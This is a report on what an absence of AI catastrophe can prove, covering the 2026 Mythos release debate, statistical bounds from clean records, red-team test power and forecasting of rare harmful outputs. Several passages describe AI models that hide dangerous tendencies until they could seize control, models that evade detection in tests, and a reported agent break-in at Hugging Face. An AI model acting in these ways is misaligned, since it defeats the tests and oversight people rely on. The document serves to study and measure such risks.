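# Measuring progress on AI safety when the absence of disaster may mean success or delay

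## Why a record without disasters has several explanations

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work addresses everyday failures that people can count, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Other work aims to prevent catastrophes, which are rare and very large harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospitals across a country or AI systems escaping human control. Nobody can count the catastrophes that safety work prevented. Observers instead have a clean record, meaning a period or a number of trials in which nobody observed the event of concern. A clean record fits several different accounts of how large the danger was and how the safety work affected it.

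### A quiet spring in 2026

By February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had a new class of models, called Mythos, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to carry out attacks. Anthropic did not release the models to the public. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which would let Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners use a preview of Mythos to secure important software before attackers had a comparable model. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger Zvi called the restriction necessary and every alternative vastly worse. On 9 June Anthropic released a Mythos-tier model to everyone (Nolan, 2026).

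Spring passed without a catastrophe, and critics concluded that the alarm over Claude Mythos had been overblown. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that "the world has not ended" two months after the alarm, and described the episode as a sales routine of scare, hype and release. He had been more generous in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed, but he found the company's restraint admirable.

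Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the opposite conclusion about the same months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Amodei listed the four-month wait among nine decisions that had cost the company money and made AI safer. Both sides are making claims about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in February, which nobody observed.

The quarrel had a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Many researchers saw this as a deliberate effort to create hype, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions in stages. Midway through, it wrote that malicious use of the version already out could change its plan to release the full one, so the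 absence of misuse became part of the test for release. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of all threats. Seven years later, The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* said the old concerns had "seemed somewhat overblown". That may be right, but OpenAI had released the model slowly because of those concerns, and nobody knows how a sudden release would have gone.

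### Five explanations

Perhaps the measures worked, and partners repaired flaws that attackers would have used, which lowered the total probability of a catastrophe. This report calls that risk avoided. Anthropic hopes for this outcome, which it describes as "a permanent advantage for defenders". Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Other evidence suggests that very few flaws have been repaired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The ledger must miss some repairs, since Mozilla alone patched more flaws than the ledger marks as fixed. Still, it gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the last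 two months, which is a poor rate for a programme that protects people only when flaws are fixed. A government that believes the measures worked should keep them next year, because the danger would return without them.

A delay can also keep the record free of disasters for a while. In the months before general release, Anthropic wrote that it needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Holding the model back gave it time to build them. Meanwhile, other developers were catching up, and Constantin reported that by October Anthropic judged the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly equal to Mythos at exploits. If attackers can get the capability elsewhere while most of the flaws remain open, the restriction postponed the danger without reducing it, a possibility that a later section treats formally. On this reading, next year's policy has a deadline, and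 the question is what defenders will have finished by then. Anthropic's next delay at least came with a condition of this sort. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Amodei might extend the wait if safety and security progress did not satisfy the company by January.

The danger may also have been small all along, in which case next year's policy should relax the measures and spend the money on something else. VulnCheck leans toward this explanation. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws early, if attackers had lacked access to the model, or if nobody had noticed the attacks. Better evidence for a small danger comes from the security practitioners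 Vicens interviewed for Reuters in May, in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*. One researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI tools had for months, if not years, found more bugs than anyone could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. That argument would be just as strong if there had been many attacks in the spring.

Luck is the explanation people like least. Suppose that a catastrophe has a one in ten chance of happening each year and that the safeguards do nothing at all. Nine years in ten will still be quiet. (The next section works out how long a quiet stretch must last before it means much.) At least one event in the spring of 2026 could have gone differently. On 11 May, Vicens reports, Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and was planning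 to exploit it on a mass scale. Vicens does not connect the group with Mythos, so the episode does not test Glasswing, but it does suggest that the quiet depended partly on who happened to be looking. If the quiet was luck, next year is as dangerous as last year, and policy should tighten despite the clean record.

Finally, harm may have occurred without anyone recording it. VulnCheck's two exploited flaws are only those that somebody caught attackers using, and competent intruders try not to be caught. OpenAI's admission about GPT-2 concerned the same gap. People who read a machine-written lie may not recognise it, and they have no particular reason to report it to the developer. A policymaker who suspects unrecorded harm should fund detection and reporting first, because it is too early to debate how strict the rules should be when nobody knows what has been happening under the present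 ones.

These explanations can all be partly true. Patching may have removed some of the danger, delay may have postponed more of it, and a few attacks may have gone unseen. Events outside the safety programme also affect the record. Three days after the general release, according to IBTimes UK, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company responded by disabling commercial access. Access was still off ten days later, so a June without disasters does not show that the public release was harmless.

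### Terms for the evidence

Six terms recur below. Most come from industrial and transport safety, where people have used them for decades, and they apply imperfectly to AI.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which the system caused harm or took part in causing it | A car hits a cyclist | AI agents break into another company's database |
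| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it could have | A car runs a red light across an empty junction | Google detects a planned mass attack that relies on an AI-found flaw |
| Exposure | The amount of use, time or distance over which incidents could have happened; the denominator of a rate | Kilometres driven | Tasks that AI agents carry out |
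| Safeguard | Any technical or organisational barrier between a danger and harm | A seat belt | A filter that blocks requests for attack code, or a limit on who may use a model |
| Lagging indicator | A measure that moves only after harm has occurred | Road deaths per year | AI-found flaws that attackers have exploited |
| Leading indicator | A measure of conditions that make harm more or less likely, readable before any harm occurs | The share of drivers who wear seat belts | Working exploits that a model writes in a fixed test |

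Exposure is the factor that public arguments most often leave out. By late May about 200 organisations were using Mythos through Glasswing, and Anthropic had picked them because they defend software. Their clean record is very little evidence of how safe the same model would be if millions of strangers used it.

The Mythos figures also include both lagging and leading indicators. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws, a lagging indicator, stood at two after seven months. Anthropic had a leading indicator before the launch. It had asked its earlier model, Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment, The Indian Express reported. A leading indicator like this changes early, but somebody still has to show that what it measures leads to harm.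 Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, agreed in the Reuters report that Mythos was a real technical advance but said nobody yet knew how it would translate to the field.

Incidents do not settle arguments by themselves either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how reports of such behaviour encourage two stories at once, one in which the agents are an independent intelligence that threatens humanity and another in which they are overhyped, badly configured business software. Observers have even more room to disagree about what the absence of a disaster means.

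### The preparedness paradox and two ideas people confuse with it

Good preparation tends to make a danger look exaggerated afterwards, because observers take the reduced damage as a sign that the threat was small. This is called the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh noted that nobody talked about acid rain or the ozone hole any more and suggested that they had never been worth worrying about, but governments had acted on both. Security professionals faced a similar problem after the repair of computer systems before the year 2000. According to ASIS International, their professional association, they would have been blamed for lack of foresight if systems had collapsed, but were seen as alarmists when no collapse came.

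The paradox can change behaviour as well as opinion. When a levee keeps a plain dry for decades, people come to believe that the plain does not flood and build houses on it, so the next flood to top the levee destroys more. The paradox also affects budgets. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, whose writers reject most claims of existential risk from AI, agrees that societies spend too little on defence against catastrophe. A 2019 report had estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments did not spend the money. Normal Tech attributes this to voters rewarding relief and ignoring preparedness.

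Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can misuse the preparedness paradox by claiming that the warning worked and that the public doesn't appreciate it. The paradox explains why people might undervalue a success, but it gives no evidence that a particular quiet year was one, because the year would have been just as quiet if the warning had been a false alarm.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called this the prevention paradox, but the paradox that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981 is a different idea. It concerns where cases of a disease come from, not how people judge the danger afterwards. Suppose a town has 1,000 people with a 10% risk of some illness and 100,000 people with a 1% risk. The high-risk group will produce about 100 cases and the low-risk group about 1,000, because it is so much larger. A measure that cuts the low risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%,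 prevents as many cases as fully protecting everyone at high risk, although hardly anyone in the larger group would notice the benefit.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that doesn't come true because people hear it and act. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed, but they repent and it is spared. The term describes a forecast's effect on events, whereas the preparedness paradox describes how people misjudge those events later, so each can occur without the other. People living behind a levee can misjudge the danger of flooding even if nobody ever forecast a particular flood. A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts without anyone misjudging the danger later, as long as people remember why they acted.

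### Why AI catastrophe is harder to judge than road safety

Road safety also depends on preventing harm, yet people accept that it can be measured. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, explains why safety is easier to measure for cars than for AI. Manufacturers crash-test cars to get a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers try new models where there is little traffic. If these tests miss a fault, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents before the manufacturer recalls the car and improves the design.

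AI catastrophe lacks most of this, starting with past events to study. Cars kill people every day, so researchers can soon see whether a new safety rule reduces deaths. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review at the time of GPT-2 that the field would need a huge number of historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, it would have to generate its own evidence. Staged release was an attempt to do so, but it generates evidence about releases and cannot supply past catastrophes to compare them with.

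The systems also change faster than a record can build up. Five years of crash data on a car mostly apply to the car people will drive next year. But the number of exploits rose from two to 181 between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and its next model, Mythos, so a clean record for Opus 4.6 would have been weak evidence about Mythos. Karnofsky compares the difficulty to testing human medicine only on laboratory mice, because testers cannot learn how a stronger model would behave from one that is too weak to deceive them.

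Researchers also lack an untreated comparison group. When one state requires seat belts and its neighbour does not, they can compare road deaths in the two states. But Anthropic did not release Mythos in February, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had. Comparing developers does not help much, because one company's model can harm everybody, including a more careful company's customers.

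Even the tests can mislead in a way that crash tests do not. If a developer changes its training method and then catches its models in fewer deceptions, the models may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection, and Karnofsky points out that the count alone doesn't show which. Harm can therefore go unrecorded even in the laboratory. Volkswagen programmed engines to run their emissions controls only during official tests, and Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this partly by measuring the cars' emissions on real roads. The equivalent test for AI, which nobody should run, would be to give a system a real opportunity to take control from humans and see what it does.

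The commentator Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, thinks the worry is overdone. He argues that dangerous technologies usually show their dangers quickly, and that cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people from the start. He adds that many alarming AI results come from tests with the safeguards switched off, which is like judging cars by crashes without seat belts or airbags. This is a fair warning about how to read such tests. The argument about speed works for harms that come in many small, separate events, and a few quiet years are decent evidence that AI does not cause those in great numbers. It works less well for a single very large event. Nuclear weapons, which are also on Hanania's list, did kill people right away, but the deaths of 1945 are no basis for estimating the chance of a nuclear war between two armed states.

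Road safety can also improve by learning from its failures, because people remain after every crash to investigate it and change the rules. That would probably be true after an AI-assisted cyberattack, even a terrible one. It might not be true if AI systems took control from humans, since the people who would have ordered a recall would no longer have the power to do so.

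## What a period with no catastrophe can prove

Statisticians judge a clean record by asking how likely it would be if the system were dangerous. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p and that no trial affects another. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely when p is large, so observing one is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians exclude every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the borderline value is about 3/n.

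If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding when to deploy AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what one believed before the trials began.

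Medicine adopted the rule early. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, explained it to doctors. A surgeon who has done a new operation 30 times without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

The bound is looser when people are watching for many kinds of event. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple correction. If there are M kinds of event and the bound must cover every kind not yet seen, the 3 in the rule becomes ln(M/0.05). For a hundred kinds that is 7.6, so the bound is about two and a half times as high.

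### Four clean years

The same reasoning works for time. If catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe in the four years since. That record excludes only rates above about 0.75 a year, at which more than half of all years would contain a catastrophe. Hardly anyone has predicted a rate that high, so the record rules out few forecasts. Excluding an annual risk of 10% by the same standard would take 29 years without a catastrophe, and excluding 2% would take 149.

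Four clean years are still weak evidence of lower risk, even though they fail a 95% test. In Bayes' rule, the strength of evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the risk is 2% a year, the chance of four clean years is 0.98^4, or 92%. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is 0.90^4, or 66%. The ratio is about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now put about 58% on the lower one, and their estimate of next year's risk should fall from 6% to 5.3%. Someone who began at ten to one for the higher risk should still favour it by about seven to one. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence in the lower risk would take 35 clean years.

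A record without catastrophe, however long, cannot distinguish between two explanations that imply the same level of risk. Suppose one person thinks AI carries a 2% annual risk of catastrophe regardless of safety work, and another thinks the risk would be 10% but safety work has reduced it to 2%. Both views imply a 92% chance of four years without catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio between them is one, and it would still be one after a century. People need evidence about the safeguards themselves to tell whether safety work succeeded or the danger was small to begin with.

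### Why a bound is not an estimate

Particle physics provides the clearest account of how to misread an upper bound on risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists responded partly by pointing to the absence of past disasters. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Stars also do not seem to be turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Dar and colleagues used the evidence from stars to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that the collider would quickly destroy the Earth during its ten years of operation.

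Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring. The other group's most cautious bound, based on the Moon, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European laboratory, called this multiplication absurd. Kent replied that standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people.

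Yet Kent did not believe that the collider would kill 120 people. He thought that if current physics was right, the true risk was exactly zero, and every observation in the two analyses was consistent with that. A clean record sets an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show how far below that limit the risk lies. Kent advised treating a bound as the worst case and asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk were known to equal it. Dar and colleagues had instead concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk equaled their bound, one destroyed Earth would be expected in that time.

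People can make both mistakes with AI. The bound of 0.75 a year is an upper limit on the risk, not a forecast that a catastrophe next year is more likely than not. It is also useless as reassurance, because nobody would accept a risk that high. If AI is safe, the case for believing so has to rest mostly on something other than the record, as the case for the collider rested mostly on theory. Kent adds that such arguments may not be independent of the record. The physicists needed theoretical assumptions to calculate their bounds, so an error in the theory could have undermined both the bounds and the theoretical case.

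### How much testing very high reliability needs

Engineers of flight-control software faced the same arithmetic decades ago. A common target for the most critical systems on an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian version: an assessor who has seen a system run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give roughly even odds that it will run for another t. On that reasoning, four years of AI without a catastrophe imply a roughly even chance of four more.

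Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy to that standard takes around ten billion hours, or more than a million years, and running ten thousand copies at once still takes 114 years. They also found that the testing can't be avoided by having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes just as much testing.

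Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the simplest case, in which showing that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. This figure follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

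Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as five billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact binomial formula.

A more basic complaint is that nobody starts from ignorance. A reliability researcher who had revisited the RAND problem with colleagues wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that no company would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. On this view, the realistic question is how much clean driving adds to the confidence that the precautions already justify. This is right, and it makes the result less bleak, but the case for safety then depends mostly on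 the precautions, so somebody has to check them.

### What a clean test shows about an AI model

AI developers, unlike carmakers, can run thousands of trials in an afternoon. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out how much evidence such trials provide. Testers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests to see whether it complies. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. The table converts Kaur's results into odds for a list of 520 requests, the length of AdvBench, a widely used public test.

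| Harm rate of the more dangerous model | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the more dangerous model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the more dangerous model |
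| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 to 1 for the safer model | 2 to 1 for the more dangerous model |

Kaur correctly stresses that seeing no harmful answers is stronger evidence than seeing one when harm is common, and weaker when harm is rare. For 520 requests, the two are equally strong at a rate of about 1 in 750. The claim about common harm is less surprising than it sounds. At a rate of 1 in 100, the more dangerous model should have produced about five harmful answers, so seeing only one favours the safer model. The rate must fall in a narrow band, between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, for seeing no harmful answers to outweigh a failure that counts against the model.

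The imbalance is severe for rare harms. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is the more dangerous one, while 520 clean answers barely change them. Kaur also calculated how many requests a test needs for a dangerous model to have less than a 5% chance of passing without a harmful answer. If the model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, the test needs 299 requests, and most public tests have that many. At 1 in 1,000 it needs 2,995, but the largest of the eight tests Kaur reviewed has 2,100. At 1 in 100,000 it needs 299,572. Nobody knows how often a current model would give real help with, say, a biological weapon, but if the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000, adding requests is not a practical way to find out.

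These figures assume that every request is an independent trial, but test writers produce many requests from a few templates, so the answers tend to agree. If a list has 25 requests per template and the correlation within a template is 0.1, it carries about as much information as a list of independent requests 29% as long. The requests may also differ from those that users send. Kaur compared two public tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on harm in use. Kaur concedes that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the tests might still resemble what attackers send.

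Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list. Suppose an expert team would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. A single failed attempt by that team gives odds of 9 to 1 for safety, as much evidence as about 4,400 clean requests at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team must know both success rates. If it would break a safe model just as often as a dangerous one, its failure is not evidence of safety. Developers could measure the team's success rate on dangerous models by having it attack a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

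### Harms that need several steps

Many feared harms require an AI agent to complete a chain of steps, such as getting onto a server, copying itself and acquiring money. Complete successes are so rare that testing the whole chain is impractical, so testers prepare a starting point before each step and run the agent from there. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. On one four-step task, both models failed all ten unaided attempts at every step.

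*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record with no catastrophe proves about an agent that keeps trying. Testing each step of a task separately greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Forty clean runs, ten per step, are compatible at 97.5% confidence with a success rate of up to about 9% on each step. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of completing all four is up to 0.09⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Establishing the same limit by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 clean runs.

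How reassuring this is depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that the agent ever finishes the task. If every failure makes the agent start over, the record covers 169 attempts at individual steps by a simple bound, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the same record covers only 10 attempts, because the agent then needs only four successes in total rather than four in a row. A developer therefore has to find out whether the agent can save its work before relying on a clean record. A safeguard that wipes the agent's progress after a failure may be more useful than many extra tests.

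The multiplication has the weakness that Butler and Finelli found in software. It assumes that the chance of passing each step stays below the tested limit whatever happened earlier. If one hidden factor, such as a trick that works everywhere, decides all the steps, an agent that passes the first will pass the rest, and the risk is close to 9% instead of 6 in 100,000. The agent may also reach a step in a better position than the one the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their method does not test this assumption, and they cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that step-by-step estimates can understate success on the whole task.

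### Forecasting failures before they appear

One refusal doesn't show how often a language model would give a harmful answer to the same request, because models choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and give instructions once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. For 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the best record, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. None of the requests used a jailbreak, meaning a trick to get around the model's training.

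Those hidden probabilities make forecasting possible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a small set of requests and measured the chance that each one produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. They kept only the ten requests with the highest chances. According to extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, these top values should grow in a regular way as requests accumulate. If p is the probability, −log(−log p) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted that line and extended it to a much larger number of requests.

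One set of forecasts used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings in the main misuse experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more serious error because they can lead developers to release a dangerous model.

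This improves on counting failures because a developer can see signs of danger before any failure is recorded, but it has limits. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond a thousand times their sample size, while deployed models receive billions of requests. In most of their misuse tests, they measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking for different things. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could by itself change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude.

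### Whether the future resembles the past

Every calculation so far assumes that future trials will be like past ones. One possible difference is that there will be more of them. If a past exposure P produced no catastrophes, the rule of three bounds the rate at 3/P, so the expected number of catastrophes over a future exposure F can be as high as 3 × F/P. The size of the past record therefore matters only relative to future exposure. If a company has handled a billion requests without a catastrophe and expects another billion tomorrow, the bound still allows an expected three catastrophes tomorrow.

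Counting in years makes the bound too low when use is growing. Suppose that use of AI doubles every year. Four years without a catastrophe then cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use, and the fifth year adds 16. Counted by use, the upper bound for the fifth year is 3.2 expected catastrophes, compared with 0.75 when counted by years. The danger per unit of use may be tiny, but as long as use keeps doubling, each year will add more use than all the earlier years combined.

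The systems and their surroundings change too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a well-behaved system can go wrong after release. It may meet a "black swan", an input too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. Or conditions may shift, for example because users together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. More testing of the same kind, in the amounts given above, helps with black swans but does little about a shift in conditions.

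Srivastava's procedure lists what each test result depends on, such as the model, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. When one of these changes, the developer checks which results relied on it. A major change to the model cancels any result that depends critically on the model, and the corresponding safety claim goes back to "unresolved". Srivastava has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, but it is a sensible response to the common mistake of carrying last year's clean record over to this year's model without a reason to think it still applies.

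### Whether weaker systems' records carry over to stronger ones

One of the main disagreements in AI safety is over how much of a safety record still applies when the model changes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind Normal Tech, think a good deal of it does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI systems get power over important decisions only when people give it to them, and that people do this slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. A system has to work reliably on less important tasks long before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, so one that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail while the damage is still small. The new model doesn't have to resemble the old one, because what carries over is the practice of giving systems more responsibility in small steps and stopping when something goes wrong. That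 practice has a long record in other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well only until it has power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and deployment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that almost nothing developers learn before an AI is able to kill everyone will still hold once one is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their methods only before that point, but need them to work after it on the first try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach to repair if something fails in space.

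Suppose one model would never try to take control from humans, and another would try as soon as it could succeed. While both are too weak to succeed, the second would gain nothing by trying. If it understands this, it behaves exactly like the first. Good behaviour is then equally probable from either model, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of good behaviour is evidence about which model we have.

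The condition "if it understands its position" matters because a model too weak to plan around its situation has no reason to hide its tendencies. Developers can therefore learn something from the record of such models about what their training methods produce, though that evidence gets weaker as models become better at recognising tests. The argument about small steps also has a gap, because people can't control how large the next jump in a model's abilities will be, even if they expand its authority gradually. Mythos became vastly better than its predecessor at writing exploits during training, before anyone had given it more responsibility.

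The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it is to settle the dispute with incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that, as they would expect, a dangerous tendency appeared in a survivable form and OpenAI could then work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that agents did something dangerous that nobody wanted, and that a repair that works on these agents may not work on stronger ones. Such an event was fairly likely under both views, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

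The record of weaker systems seems to be decent evidence about careless failures, which tend to appear early and often, but poor evidence about deliberate ones. The absence of catastrophes adds little, because even if the record carried over perfectly to stronger systems, four years without a catastrophe would favour a 2% annual risk over a 10% annual risk by only 1.4 to 1. Most of the evidence worth debating is in the far larger record of ordinary use.

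### Catastrophes that nobody could have observed

A final difficulty applies only to disasters that kill everyone. Nobody would survive to record one, so every observer sees a past without one, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper of that name, which applied it to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers.

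Survivors can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that usually leaves no survivors. If 100 planets with intelligent life each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors only one time in ten, about 50 would have no catastrophe, and about five of the other 50 would have survivors. Historians on five of these 55 planets, or 9%, would find a catastrophe in their records. If they took 9% as the risk, they would underestimate it more than fivefold. The error is greater for more lethal events. Evidence from elsewhere avoids this problem. The strangelet argument, for example, relies on distant stars, and people on Earth would have survived to see those stars destroyed.

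In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas accepts that some past events are impossible to observe but denies that this biases estimates of risk in the way that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom claim. A short calculation supports him. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability that a civilisation lives through n periods and records k catastrophes is proportional to p^k × q^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The factor q^k does not depend on p, so it cancels when we compare a high value of p with a low one. The survivors should therefore draw the same conclusion about p as they would if survival had been certain.

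The calculation counts survival itself as evidence, which defenders of the anthropic shadow dispute. They take the observer's existence for granted, because nobody could have discovered that they did not exist. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that this is a mistake. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

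This dispute makes little difference to what AI's short history can show. If Thomas is right, four years without extinction favour an annual extinction risk of 2% over one of 10% by the usual 1.4 to 1. If the defenders of the anthropic shadow are right, those years are no evidence either way. The shadow does not arise for catastrophes that leave plenty of people to record them, such as an AI-assisted attack that shut down a country's hospitals.

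## Risk avoided and risk postponed

Safety work can make a catastrophe less likely ever to happen, or it can postpone the danger. Both make a catastrophe less likely in the next few years. To tell them apart, people have to consider when the risk occurs as well as how large it is.

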